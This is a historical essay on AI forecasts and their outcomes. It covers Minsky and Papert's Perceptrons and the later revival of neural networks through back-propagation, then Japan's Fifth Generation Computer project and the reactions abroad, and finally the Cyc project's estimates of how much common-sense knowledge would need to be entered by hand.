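Minsky had gone to school with Rosenblatt in the Bronx and had built his own neural network machine in 1951. Their arguments at conferences drew an audience. After Papert arrived at MIT in 1963, he and Minsky spent several years working out which patterns a perceptron could recognise with reasonable computing resources. The theorems in *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) mostly concern what a perceptron can compute with any setting of its weights, so a better learning rule would not overcome the limits they establish.

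The best-known limit concerns *exclusive-or*, the task of switching on when exactly one of two inputs is on. It is simpler than most of the book, and other researchers had published it by 1961. The third column of the table lists the conditions a single threshold unit with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and threshold *θ* would have to meet to perform this task.

| Inputs | Correct output | Needed from a single unit | Hidden unit A | Hidden unit B | A − B |
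|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 < *θ* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | *w*₁ ≥ *θ* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | *w*₂ ≥ *θ* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ < *θ* | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≥ 2*θ*. The first condition makes *θ* positive, so 2*θ* is larger than *θ*, and the sum of the weights must exceed *θ*. The last condition requires the opposite, so no weights can satisfy all the conditions.

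Two *hidden units*, A and B, placed between the inputs and the output, solve the problem. Each adds up the inputs. A has a threshold of 0.5, so it switches on if at least one input is on. B has a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only if both are on. An output unit that subtracts B from A and has a threshold of 0.5 then gives the right answer every time.

The Mark I already had units between its sensors and its responses, so it could in principle compute exclusive-or on two sensors. A single association unit connected to both sensors could perform B's function. Minsky and Papert therefore asked how much of the retina an association unit would have to depend on. The *order* of a perceptron is the largest number of retina points that any one of its association units depends on. A perceptron suits a task if the order the task needs stays small as the retina grows. Convexity easily meets this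 condition. A shape is convex if no gap separates any two of its points along a straight line, and this can be checked by looking at points three at a time.

Parity, the question of whether an odd number of points is on, needs the highest order possible. Suppose a perceptron of order *k* computes it on a retina of *n* points. Parity depends only on how many points are on, so we can shuffle the points in every possible way, average the weighted sums and still have a total on the correct side of the threshold. That average depends only on *m*, the number of points that are on, and it is a polynomial in *m* of degree at most *k*. For parity it must be below the threshold when *m* is 0, reach it at 1, fall below it at 2 and so on up to *n*. It therefore crosses the threshold *n* times, so its degree must be at least *n*, and at least one association unit has to see the whole retina. Exclusive-or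 is parity on two points, and a perceptron of order 1 can't compute it because a straight line can't go up and come down again. The Mark I could not have learned parity on its full retina, because it had 400 sensors and at most 40 of them were wired to each association unit.

Minsky and Papert found the exclusive-or contradiction on a larger scale in the problem of deciding whether a figure is all in one piece. A long figure in two pieces can be drawn so that a small change at either end joins them, but making both changes leaves it in two pieces again. If each association unit covers only a small area, no unit covers both ends. Each change must raise the total enough to pass the threshold, so the two together raise it even further, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected. Without the limit on area, a perceptron for a retina of 100 by 100 points would still need association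 units that each take input from many hundreds of points.

Minsky and Papert also objected that the convergence theorem guarantees only eventual success, which trying every possible setting of the weights would also achieve. What matters in practice is how quickly learning works, and they proved that for some patterns the time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the retina. They saw no value in experiments that ignored what would happen when a small model was enlarged. The forecasts based on the General Problem Solver had the same flaw.

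Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in a 1970 review that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. This is a fair defense of the perceptron as a model of human perception, but not as a general-purpose learning machine. It also raises doubt about whether parity and connectedness were good tests of what networks would be useful for. Block also objected that enthusiasts had only ever regarded the simple perceptron as a "temporary handhold" on the way to networks with more layers and feedback.

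### The intuitive judgment

The theorems hold, but they cover only perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert offered an opinion about networks with more layers. They saw no reason to expect these networks to share the perceptron's attractive features, such as its learning theorem. They called it an important research problem to clarify or reject "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". They added that somebody might discover a powerful convergence theorem, or a profound reason why nobody had found one.

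*Quote Origin* (O'Toole, 2026), a notice of an article about the phrase, calls the judgment "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". Large multilayer networks now underlie most leading AI systems, so the judgment was wrong. Still, Minsky and Papert had labelled it as intuition and asked others to test it, which is more than Simon did for his 1957 forecasts. Its main weakness as a forecast was that it had no time limit and no stated test of sterility, so even a decade of poor results could not have confirmed it.

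Many readers gave the judgment about multilayer networks the same authority as the theorems around it. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, blamed AI's culture of judging whole kinds of machine as good or bad, and pointed out that more than half the book was about what perceptrons could do. But he conceded that the book had misleadingly suggested that one-layer networks were the heart of the approach. He also acknowledged "some hostility" behind the research, partly because he and Minsky thought money and effort were being wasted on practical applications of networks.

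### Did the book kill the field?

In the popular account, *Perceptrons* halted neural network research. The course text *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* accepts the book's theorems but blames the AI community's interpretation of them for more than a decade in which such research was almost completely abandoned. Minsky made a similar claim in 1981, telling the writer Jeremy Bernstein that the book had stopped papers on perceptrons and that no significant one had appeared for ten years. He thought the book had been too thorough and had left students nothing to do.

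The dates do not fit this account well. Olazaran shows that two of the three main American groups had left the field by about 1966, three years before *Perceptrons* came out.

- At Stanford University, Bernard Widrow had devised a learning rule of his own for single-layer networks. His group then tried to train two layers at once and, as he put it, "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". He took the rule to adaptive antennas, where it worked very well, and other engineers later used it in modems and to remove echoes from telephone lines.
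- At the Stanford Research Institute, the builders of a network called Minos couldn't train a second layer either, and their money was running out. They hired one of Minsky's students to teach them the programming language Lisp, and went on to build the robot Shakey by symbolic methods.
- Rosenblatt stayed. He was planning a perceptron called Tobermory that would see, hear and speak, but he could not get the money for large machines.

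The same obstacle stopped all three groups. The learning rule needs a target, *t*, for each unit it trains. An operator can supply the target for an output unit, but nobody knows in advance what a hidden unit should output. Researchers had discussed this difficulty in print by 1961.

The critics may still share some of the blame. Minsky had argued against perceptrons since the late 1950s and had consulted for the Stanford Research Institute group, so his views could have hurt the field long before he published the book. Charles Rosen, who led that group, recalled that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". But the same people told Olazaran that they had run out of ideas, and Widrow said he left because of the failure to train networks with several layers.

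The effect of *Perceptrons* on Rosenblatt's funding is harder to determine. Marvin Denicoff, who managed grants at ONR, was sure that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before 1969. He said ONR typically had $40,000 or $50,000 for a project, whereas the Pentagon's research agency ARPA could spend millions and had chosen to fund symbolic AI. Richard O'Brien, a Cornell colleague, remembered Rosenblatt having hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until the Mansfield Amendment, a clause in the 1970 military budget that required research to have direct military relevance. The amendment and the book came so close together that nobody can separate their effects on his remaining funding. Rosenblatt died in a sailing accident in July 1971, on his 43rd birthday.

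After 1969, the judgment that multilayer networks were sterile probably did most of its harm by discouraging people from entering the field. Stephen Grossberg, one of the few who kept working on networks through the 1970s, recalled its "dampening effects" and the hostility he met as a professor at MIT. With so few researchers left, there was little progress, which seemed to confirm the judgment.

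Olazaran, a sociologist of science who holds that evidence alone never ends a controversy, goes further. He argues that the critics won because they had stronger allies, in particular ARPA and the digital computer. His argument is persuasive for the "sterile" remark, which had little evidence behind it. It is less persuasive for the decline as a whole, since his own interviews show capable people failing at a technical problem they badly wanted to solve.

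### Back-propagation

*Back-propagation* solved the problem of the missing target. A threshold unit is either on or off, so a tiny change in one of its weights usually makes no difference to the output, and a learning procedure gets no hint about which way to move. Back-propagation replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, so that every small change in a weight slightly changes the final error. The network first computes its output in the normal way. The procedure then works backwards from the error at the output, using the chain rule of calculus to give each hidden unit a share of the blame:

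*δⱼ* = *f*′(*sⱼ*) Σₖ *wₖⱼδₖ*

Here *δⱼ* is the blame assigned to hidden unit *j*, and *f*′(*sⱼ*) is the slope of the unit's curve at its current total input *sⱼ*. The sum adds up the blame of each unit that *j* feeds, multiplied by the weight of the connection from *j* to that unit. Each weight into *j* then changes by *ηδⱼvᵢ*, where *vᵢ* is the signal arriving through that connection. This has the same form as Rosenblatt's rule, with *δⱼ* in place of (*t* − *o*).

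In the early 1960s, control engineers optimised flight paths with much the same calculation as backpropagation. Paul Werbos proposed it for neural networks in the 1970s, with little immediate effect. It spread after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published it in 1986. That year Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues also published *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the manifesto of the revived field. In one of the book's demonstrations, a network learned exclusive-or from 2,232 presentations of the inputs.

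Back-propagation had no guarantee like Rosenblatt's, and it can settle on weights that are better than all their near neighbours but still poor. Minsky and Papert had thought that a powerful convergence theorem might rescue multilayer networks, but the field revived without one, because a procedure that usually worked was enough. Papert recalled that in late 1985 he would have refused to believe these ideas were about to become the field's main talking point.

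### Were the pessimists right about their own day?

One defence of the judgment is that networks needed better computers. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at ONR, thought a large perceptron would have been pointless before modern chips. That is plausible for machines like the Mark I, which had a motor for every weight. But Papert rejected this explanation for the revival of networks, writing that the revival's influential demonstrations "could have been done in 1970 with ease".

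Rough arithmetic supports him. The exclusive-or network needs at most a few hundred arithmetic operations for each example it is shown, or under a million in all, which the IBM 704 of the 1958 demonstration could have done in a few minutes. The network that Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from the US mail needed far more computation. It had about 65,000 connections and was shown about 168,000 examples during training. At six operations per connection for each example, that comes to about 65 billion operations. The fastest computer of the mid-1960s, the Control Data 6600, performed roughly a million a second, so it would have needed most of a day.

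That covers only the final run. Researchers try many versions that fail, and dozens of days on one of the world's most expensive computers would have been hard to justify for a method with no results. They would also have had to collect and scan thousands of digits. So a pessimist who had said in 1969 that multilayer networks would do little of practical use for ten years would probably have been right. But researchers could still have found back-propagation and tested it on small problems with the hardware they had, and a handful of such results in 1970 might have kept people in the field.

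By 1988 Papert had come to accept that networks with hidden layers could learn small tasks. But he and Minsky suspected that the theory built on those tasks rested "on quicksand", because nobody had shown that performance would hold up at realistic sizes. Papert warned that networks "scale very badly". It was reasonable to ask for evidence, but the large networks built after 2012 showed that his forecast was wrong.

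Minsky never conceded that multilayer networks had escaped the limits described in *Perceptrons*, and in a later interview he blamed a "false rumor" for the belief that they had. He was partly right, since parity over many inputs can still be very hard for a network to learn from examples. But networks learned to recognise faces and translate speech without mastering parity, as Block had hinted they might in his reply.

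## Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project

While neural networks were out of favour, symbolic AI attracted one of the largest investments any government has made in an unbuilt computer design. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year effort to develop machines that could reason, converse and translate. The first four generations of computers had differed mainly in their components, from vacuum tubes to very large-scale chips, but the fifth would also work differently.

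MITI had plenty of expert advice. In 1979 the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit body, set up a committee for MITI drawn from universities, government laboratories and companies such as Fujitsu and Hitachi. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces an overview by Koichi Furukawa, a member of the planning group, who wrote that about a hundred people had held well over a hundred meetings by the end of 1981.

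The project's central idea was *logic programming*, in which a programmer writes statements in logic and the computer answers questions by drawing inferences from them. Logic would connect AI software to massively parallel hardware, because AI researchers could use it to express knowledge and engineers could divide the inferences among many processors. In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, Warren attributes this "clear and far-sighted vision" to Kazuhiro Fuchi. Fuchi chaired the committee's theory group and then led the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), which MITI and private companies founded to carry out the research. The idea had almost no track record. Furukawa recalls that nobody had done systematic research based on Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, before the project began.

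At the design stage, the project's planners bet both that engineers could build a very fast parallel machine for logical inference and that such a machine would make intelligent applications possible.

### How a logic program can run in parallel

This Prolog program has three lines:

```
parent(ann, bob).
parent(bob, cai).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines are the facts that Ann is a parent of Bob and that Bob is a parent of Cai. The third is the rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some person Y and Y is a parent of Z. If a user asks for Ann's grandchildren, the computer sets X to Ann, finds that Y can be Bob and then finds that Z can be Cai. That takes three inferences, one for the rule and one for each fact.

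The rule describes what a grandparent is but not how to search for one, so several processors can share the work. If Ann had ten children, ten processors could each look for one child's children. This is *or-parallelism*, because the processors explore alternative answers. The rule's two conditions can also run at the same time, which is *and-parallelism*. One processor finds Ann's children while another takes each name as it arrives and looks up that person's children.

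Standard Prolog tries one possibility at a time and, if that fails, goes back to the last choice and tries the next. Furukawa describes this lack of concurrency as a serious problem that the team met after adopting Prolog. Kazunori Ueda, a member of the team, drew on work by researchers abroad to design a parallel alternative, Guarded Horn Clauses (GHC). Each GHC rule begins with a test called a guard. The computer can check the guards of several rules at once, but as soon as one passes, it commits to that rule and discards the others.

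Commitment makes parallel processing much simpler, because processors don't have to keep track of choices they may need to undo, but the language no longer searches automatically. Suppose a program is looking for Ann's grandchildren, and only the second of her two children has children. If the program commits to the first child, it will find no grandchildren and cannot go back, so the programmer has to write instructions for checking both. Warren, a Prolog specialist at the University of Bristol, thought this removed much of the reason for using logic programming. In his view, such a program offers "no declarative view of the problem" and at best describes a parallel method for solving it.

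ICOT based its kernel language, KL1, on GHC. Of the project's two main groups, one built hardware to run KL1 quickly, and the other used KL1 to write an operating system, databases and applications. The hardware work began with PSI, a workstation for a version of Prolog, and ended with several models of the *parallel inference machine* (PIM), which ran KL1 on many processors at once.

### Targets and results

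JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981) set unusually precise targets. It put the speed of existing machines at 10,000 to 100,000 logical inferences per second (LIPS). The new machines would reach 100 million to 1 billion LIPS, making them 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. JIPDEC hoped for a prototype in 1990, and JIPDEC (1982) expected fifth-generation computers to be widely used in the 1990s.

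The project had three years for basic technology, four for subsystems and three for a complete prototype. MITI spent about 8 billion yen on the first stage, 22 billion on the second and 21 billion on the last, which ran from 1989 to 1991. It then added a year for evaluation and improvements, at an estimated 3.6 billion yen. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the total as 54.15 billion yen, or $416.54 million. The extra year gave the researchers slightly more time than planned, so the results are a fair test of their claims.

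The table compares JIPDEC's targets with the position in 1992, mainly as given in ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*.

| Area | Target in 1981 | Position in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | 100 million to 1 billion LIPS | Roughly 200 million LIPS in all, from about 1,000 processors |
| Knowledge bases | 100 to 1,000 gigabytes, with retrieval within several seconds | Working database systems, tried on biological data; ICOT's overview gives no capacity |
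| Translation | 100,000 words in several languages, 90% accurate, at no more than 30% of the cost of human translation | Not among ICOT's listed achievements |
| Question answering | At least 5,000 words and 10,000 rules, in various professional fields | Narrower systems for legal reasoning and for generating programs |
| Speech | Dictation and natural conversation with 10,000 words; identification of several hundred speakers | Not among ICOT's listed achievements |
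| Vision | Storage of about 100,000 pictures, with retrieval in a tenth of a second on average | Not among ICOT's listed achievements |
| The board game Go | Amateur grade 1 | No program played this well until the late 2000s |

The figure of 200 million LIPS is an estimate based on Furukawa's forecasts. He expected a circuit board in 2000 to reach about 20 million LIPS, 100 times the speed of a PIM board. Each PIM board held one processor, so a processor ran at about 200,000 LIPS, and 1,000 of them would reach 200 million if they never had to wait for one another. That total is within the target range, but the processors were spread over several machines. Furukawa did not expect a single large cabinet to reach 1 billion LIPS until about 2000.

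ICOT reported that its applications ran dozens to hundreds of times faster in parallel than on one processor, which suggests that programs could use the machines' theoretical speed. It also had a working parallel operating system, PIMOS. The experts' confidence in the engineering was therefore largely justified.

Almost none of the application targets came close to being met. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, argues that the public had mistaken a vision of knowledge engineering for the project's final targets. This is partly true, since Furukawa's summary of the committee's proposals has a numerical goal only for the prototype machine, and after 1982 ICOT concentrated on hardware and programming languages. But the 1981 report did list translation, speech and the other applications as targets, with numbers and a stage for reaching each one, so people who took them for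 the project's targets had not misread it.

Armstrong and colleagues' distinction between grind and insight fits these results well. Connecting a thousand processors was hard, but engineers knew roughly what the work involved. Making a computer understand ordinary speech required an insight that nobody had in 1981, and setting a deadline could not ensure that anyone would have it.

### Faster chips and missing knowledge

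JIPDEC argued for special hardware on the grounds that the speed of light limits how fast a component can work, so computers would increasingly have to gain speed from new designs and parallel processing. The physics was right, but ordinary processors could still get much faster before the limit mattered. Warren reported that by 1992 advanced commercial chips ran Prolog at least as well as ICOT's PSI machines. He thought that commercial parallel computers might also come close to the PIM if somebody moved ICOT's software onto them.

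ICOT's figures show the speed of a single sequential processor quadrupling every three years. If ordinary chips improve at that rate, a specialised machine designed to be four times faster loses its whole advantage if it takes three years longer to reach users. Bibel made much the same point, although he still believed that special hardware would be worthwhile for logic. After 1992 the project's successor spent two years adapting KL1 to standard Unix computers, because most of the software needed ICOT's machines and few people elsewhere had one.

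JIPDEC was right in the long run that AI would need massively parallel machines. The clock speeds of ordinary processors stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s, and leading AI systems now run on chips that do thousands of calculations at once. But JIPDEC expected the machines to run logical inference, and today's chips do little of that. They mostly multiply the large tables of numbers in neural networks.

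The more serious mistake was expecting so much from inference. At a billion LIPS, a computer could answer the question about Ann's grandchildren more than 300 million times a second, but it would never find a grandchild whom nobody had entered. As with the General Problem Solver, more speed extends a search by only a few steps unless good heuristics narrow the choices.

The planners knew that a knowledge base would have to be filled, and they wanted computers with abilities of learning, associating and inferring "just like ours". However, the detailed targets list learning as a single item with no numerical goal, while processor speeds and memory sizes fill many pages. In practice, people had to write the rules. Another project, Cyc, took up the question of how many rules common sense would require.

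ICOT's finished applications show that its Parallel Inference Machine (PIM) added little. Michard (1992), in *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, found them very high in quality but thought that researchers elsewhere had developed similar ones on conventional computers. A legal-reasoning program that runs on a PIM shows that the machine works, but it would support the claim that the architecture leads to intelligent applications only if it did something that the same rules could not do on an ordinary computer.

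### How the alarm spread

Many foreign experts took the 1981 plan very seriously. The best known was Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University, a former student of Herbert Simon and a pioneer of *expert systems*, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow field. These programs were becoming big business in the early 1980s. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation estimated that one called XCON, which chose the components for customers' orders, saved it tens of millions of dollars a year.

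*Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) describes how Feigenbaum praised the Japanese project as an invited speaker in Tokyo in 1981, then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn about it. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), he and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that knowledge was replacing material resources as the source of wealth. They argued that Japan would have to lead the new industry because it had few natural resources, and that this could make it "the dominant industrial power in the world". They wanted the United States to respond with a large national project.

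The book was weak evidence that the architecture would work. Garvey argues that Feigenbaum saw the Japanese threat as a way to revive funding for American AI. His alarm may still have been sincere, but the forecast served his field whether or not it was accurate. His own theory also gave him reason to doubt the project, because he believed that a program's power came mainly from its specialised knowledge, while the Japanese were planning to multiply the speed of inference.

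Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who had written the early conversation program ELIZA, reviewed the book in October 1983. He pointed out that Simon and Newell had described nearly identical ambitions as close to realisation 25 years earlier. This outside view, based on an earlier forecast, required no knowledge of Prolog or parallel processors. It was a better guide to how the applications would turn out than Feigenbaum's expertise, but it could not have shown that the hardware would work.

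Governments mostly acted on the alarm over Japan's project. Britain's Alvey Programme, which began in 1983 and cost about $500 million, paid companies and universities to work together on chips, software engineering, knowledge-based systems and better ways for people to use computers. One of its projects, Flagship, aimed to build a parallel machine for the family of languages that includes Prolog, so Britain was partly trying the same approach as Japan. Alvey produced useful research and many contacts between universities and industry, but it did not rescue the British computer industry. In 1990 Fujitsu bought 80% of ICL, the country's leading computer company and a partner in Flagship.

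In the United States, thirteen companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, started the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about a billion dollars on it over ten years. DARPA promised the armed forces a vehicle that could drive itself, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help commanders manage naval battles. Feigenbaum later said that his book had "a huge influence" in winning support for the programme from congressional staff. He is hardly a neutral witness, and DARPA also had military reasons for the programme, but the Japanese project clearly made it easier to win support. The self-driving vehicle learned to follow roads at low speed, but it was still far from battlefield use when DARPA wound down the work in the late 1980s.

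By 1984 the governments of Japan, Britain and the United States were all paying for knowledge-based systems and new parallel computers. The British and American programmes were partly reactions to Japan's, so the three were not independent judgments that the approach was sound, though they might have looked that way to observers.

Some AI researchers were already worried. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott of Yale University introduced a panel on "the dark ages of AI" by describing a worst case for the next five years. In it, Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles don't work, the Fifth Generation makes no progress, the new AI companies fail and funding disappears. He said some people called this an "AI winter".

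Much of what McDermott warned about happened, though over a slightly longer period. Companies found that expert systems were expensive to keep up to date and failed badly on cases their rules did not cover. In 1987 the market for computers built to run Lisp, the main American AI language, collapsed as cheaper general-purpose workstations caught up with them. By the early 1990s many AI companies had closed or changed their business. McDermott gave his warning no probability, so it cannot count as a successful forecast, but it does show that experts close to the field could see in 1984 how its main projects might fail.

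### The verdict of failure and the defence

Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reprints the New York Times report of 5 June 1992, which describes the project as "fizzling to a close", with many goals unmet and no technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. Fuchi remarked that people had called the project too reckless ten years earlier and were now criticising it for failing to achieve its grand goals.

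The foreign scientists who assessed the project that month judged it much more favorably. In *Report on FGCS Project*, an evaluator from a European institute considered its scientific success "not to be disputed", but conceded that it had not yet had much influence on AI more widely. Tick (1992) reported in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that most foreign researchers called the vision of knowledge engineering and logic programming a great success and named uncompetitive hardware as the main failure.

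The evaluators understood the work far better than most journalists did, but many had built careers on logic programming. Evan Tick had spent a year at ICOT on a grant, and the European institute had research aims very similar to ICOT's. This background helped them judge the quality of KL1 but left them poorly placed to question whether logic was the right foundation for AI. Bibel put the project's economic impact in 1992 at "probably close to zero" but expected it would probably be enormous in the long run. Thirty-four years later, logic programming remains a specialised tool and few people use KL1.

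Participants had two better arguments, based on the project's research and its training of engineers. Furukawa regarded GHC as the project's most important achievement, and Warren credited ICOT with a tremendous boost to logic programming around the world. Most of ICOT's staff came from Japanese companies for three years, then returned with research experience and foreign contacts. Bibel considered this extremely important for a country that had been rather closed to international research. Ishikawa reports that the project employed around 100 young engineers, while the New York Times wrote of hundreds or perhaps thousands. If Ishikawa meant the number employed at any one time, the three-year rotation would have brought the total to between 300 and 400.

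The rotation also did some harm. Warren thought the lack of continuity, and ICOT's inability to choose most of its own staff, handicapped the research. He also criticised the fixed phases and hardware deliverables for making it hard to change direction. However, MITI set the budget year by year, and ICOT planned each stage in detail only after the previous one, an early form of staged funding. The team used that freedom to replace Prolog with KL1, but it never stopped building special machines.

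JIPDEC's 1981 report already listed original research, a leading role for Japan and experience with new kinds of research organisation among the project's purposes, so it would be unfair to dismiss the training and international contacts as later excuses. MITI achieved much of what it wanted in these areas. But a project on almost any advanced computer design could have provided the same benefits, so they are not evidence that the experts had chosen the right design.

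## Cyc and the estimate of how much knowledge common sense needs

In 1984 Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher at Stanford University, began Cyc, a project that would give an estimate of how much knowledge people would have to type into a machine. Japan's planners had not given one. Cyc was meant to contain the common sense that expert systems lacked, so that, for example, a medical program would not diagnose a rusty car with measles. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, an American research consortium, paid for the first decade. Lenat published numbers and dates as he went, which makes Cyc easier to check than most projects of its kind.

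Lenat based his reasoning on an earlier program of his, the Automated Mathematician, which started with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 heuristics. It rediscovered prime numbers, but then stopped finding interesting ideas unless Lenat added more heuristics. He concluded that a program can only learn things close to what it already contains, so people would have to write a large starting stock of knowledge by hand, which he often compared to priming a pump. He expected Cyc to learn mainly by reading after that, and eventually by running experiments.

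So his two capability claims were that people could write down enough common sense in a formal language at a reasonable cost, and that a program containing it would then learn the rest from text.

### The first estimate

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, planned to work through a one-volume desk encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long. They assumed that one person could encode a paragraph a day, a rate they called conservative. At 200 working days a year, that gives their total of 150 person-years, planned over roughly a decade.

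They also had to encode whatever an article took for granted. For a short entry on coke, the fuel, they added that half a piece of coke is still coke, and that people run industrial processes because the products are worth more than the ingredients. Even simple sentences took a long time to encode. "Grebes have small wings" could mean small compared with a metre stick, with the rest of the bird or with the wings of other water birds, and Lenat and his colleagues distinguished six possible meanings in all.

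The estimate depended heavily on how quickly this extra work would shrink. In autumn 1985 an average article needed dozens of new common-sense *frames*, records that each describe one concept. Lenat and colleagues guessed that after a few thousand articles the rate would settle at about 0.1 per article. The last 27,000 articles would then need 2,700 new frames, compared with 648,000 if the rate stayed at two dozen. They assumed a more than two-hundredfold fall in a rate they had only just begun to measure, though they published the guess and named the rate as a measure of progress.

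### From stored assertions to an answer

Frames proved awkward for statements such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", so the team moved to a logical language, CycL. Suppose that Ann is having lunch with Bob, a surgeon, and somebody asks whether she can see his heart. In a simplified form of CycL, the answer could rest on four assertions:

```
1  (isa Bob Surgeon)
2  (genls Surgeon Person)
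3  (implies (isa ?X Person) (insideBody (HeartFn ?X)))
4  (implies (insideBody ?Y) (not (canSee ?Z ?Y)))
```

The first puts Bob in the class of surgeons, and the second makes every surgeon a person. Names that begin with a question mark can stand for anything. `HeartFn` refers to the heart of whoever is named after it, so nobody has to create a separate entry for each heart.

Cyc can work backwards from the question `(canSee Ann (HeartFn Bob))`. Assertion 4 implies that the answer is "no" if Bob's heart is inside a body. Assertion 3 implies that it is inside one if Bob is a person, and assertions 1 and 2 establish that he is. Cyc can then print these steps as its explanation.

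The answer would be wrong if Bob were a patient in an operating theatre. Cyc therefore places its assertions in contexts, or *microtheories*, each with its own assumptions. An everyday microtheory might assume healthy people and adequate light, while one for heart surgery would contain a reason to answer "yes". Most assertions are true only by default, and Cyc weighs the arguments for and against a conclusion. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) explains that the team at first attached a numerical certainty to every assertion, but stopped because dozens of people were inventing numbers that nobody could keep consistent.

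With a million assertions, a general-purpose inference engine has far too many rules to try at each step, much as the General Problem Solver had too many moves. So the team kept adding specialised engines that are fast at one kind of inference, such as working out which categories exclude each other. Cyc had two engines in 1986 and more than 1,100 by 2022. In 2010 the team switched off the most general engine because it slowed everything down. As a result, Cyc can miss an answer that follows from its own assertions. When it fails, the cause may be a missing fact, a missing engine or a lack of time.

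### Forecasts and counts

| Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Most of a desk encyclopedia encoded in about a decade | The team soon turned from the articles themselves to the knowledge they left unstated |
| 1991 | From 1994 or 1995, at about 10 million facts, Cyc would gain knowledge more easily by reading than from its staff | About 1 million hand-written axioms in 1995, and no such change |
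| 1995 | "Very high" hopes for learning and language understanding in the next ten years | In 2006 people judged about half the sentences from one automatic reading system correct |
| 2001 | 10 million assertions in 2002 and 100 million by 2007, as many as a typical person knows | 2.2 million assertions in 2006 |
| 2015 | The pump was 95% primed, at 15 million assertions | About 30 million in the 2020s, with staff still checking each one by hand in 2023 |

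In *Cyc*, a 2025 "obituary" for the project, Liu puts the total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The labour is about thirteen times the 1985 estimate. In 1986 Lenat also estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules, but later accounts disagree about how much labour he predicted. Some give 350 person-years, and others give 1,000 and probably twice that. If the highest figure is right, his labour forecast was almost exact. But Cyc ended up with around a hundred times his minimum number of rules and still did not learn by reading.

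Entry was supposed to speed up as Cyc grew, because staff could copy and adapt existing knowledge. The first million axioms took about 100 person-years, or 10,000 per person-year. The next 29 million took about 1,900, or roughly 15,000 per person-year. Public figures suggest a sharper improvement late in the project, with the cost of an assertion falling from about $5 before 2010 to $0.70 after 2015. Reuse of existing knowledge might explain this drop. A more mundane explanation is that Cycorp, the company that took over Cyc at the end of 1994, was by then encoding clients' business rules, and rules are easier to encode when they are already written down.

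### A finishing line that moved

Lenat wrote in 1995 that he had set out to craft a million axioms as a "critical mass", after which learning would begin in the mid-1990s. In 1991 the estimated break-even point was ten million facts, and by 2001 Lenat spoke of 100 million. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a 2006 Cycorp paper, recasts the original plan as a series of ten-year efforts, each needing two to ten person-centuries. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat spoke of the "doneness of Cyc", with little left to add except specialist knowledge.

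Counting assertions was a poor way to measure Cyc's progress, and Lenat himself called the exact number a red herring. Cyc had about a thousand occupations and one general rule that any two have little overlap unless one is a kind of the other. Without that rule, it would have needed about a million assertions such as "surgeons are rarely masons". A better-designed knowledge base can therefore be smaller, so neither a high count nor a low one is good evidence of how close Cyc was to its goal.

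The 1985 plan by Lenat and colleagues set one milestone with a real stopping rule. If they could not represent an example of each of about 400 kinds of article, in some 10,000 frames, within a few years, it would be "time to rethink the entire project". By about 1990 Cyc had around 50,000 concepts. But this milestone measured only how much knowledge people had entered. Another milestone tested whether Cyc improved other AI programs connected to it, but the plan allowed that if performance did not rise, Cyc might simply not have reached the "knee of the curve" yet. Failure would then be a reason to add more knowledge.

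Failure should lower confidence in such a claim, but only gradually. Suppose a funder in 1984 thinks it 50% likely that some number of assertions will start Cyc learning by reading, and gives 10% each to 100,000, a million, ten million, 100 million and a billion. Cyc then passes ten million assertions without starting to learn this way. That rules out the first three numbers, leaving 20 percentage points for the other two and 50 for there being no such number. The funder's confidence should therefore fall from 50% to 20/70, or about 29%.

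Meanwhile, the chance that the next tenfold increase will work has risen from 10% at the start to 10/70, or 14%, because fewer candidates remain. Each failure therefore makes trying another increase look slightly more worthwhile, unless the funder notices that each one costs about ten times as much as the last. A funder who also adds a higher candidate to the list after each failure may never lose confidence.

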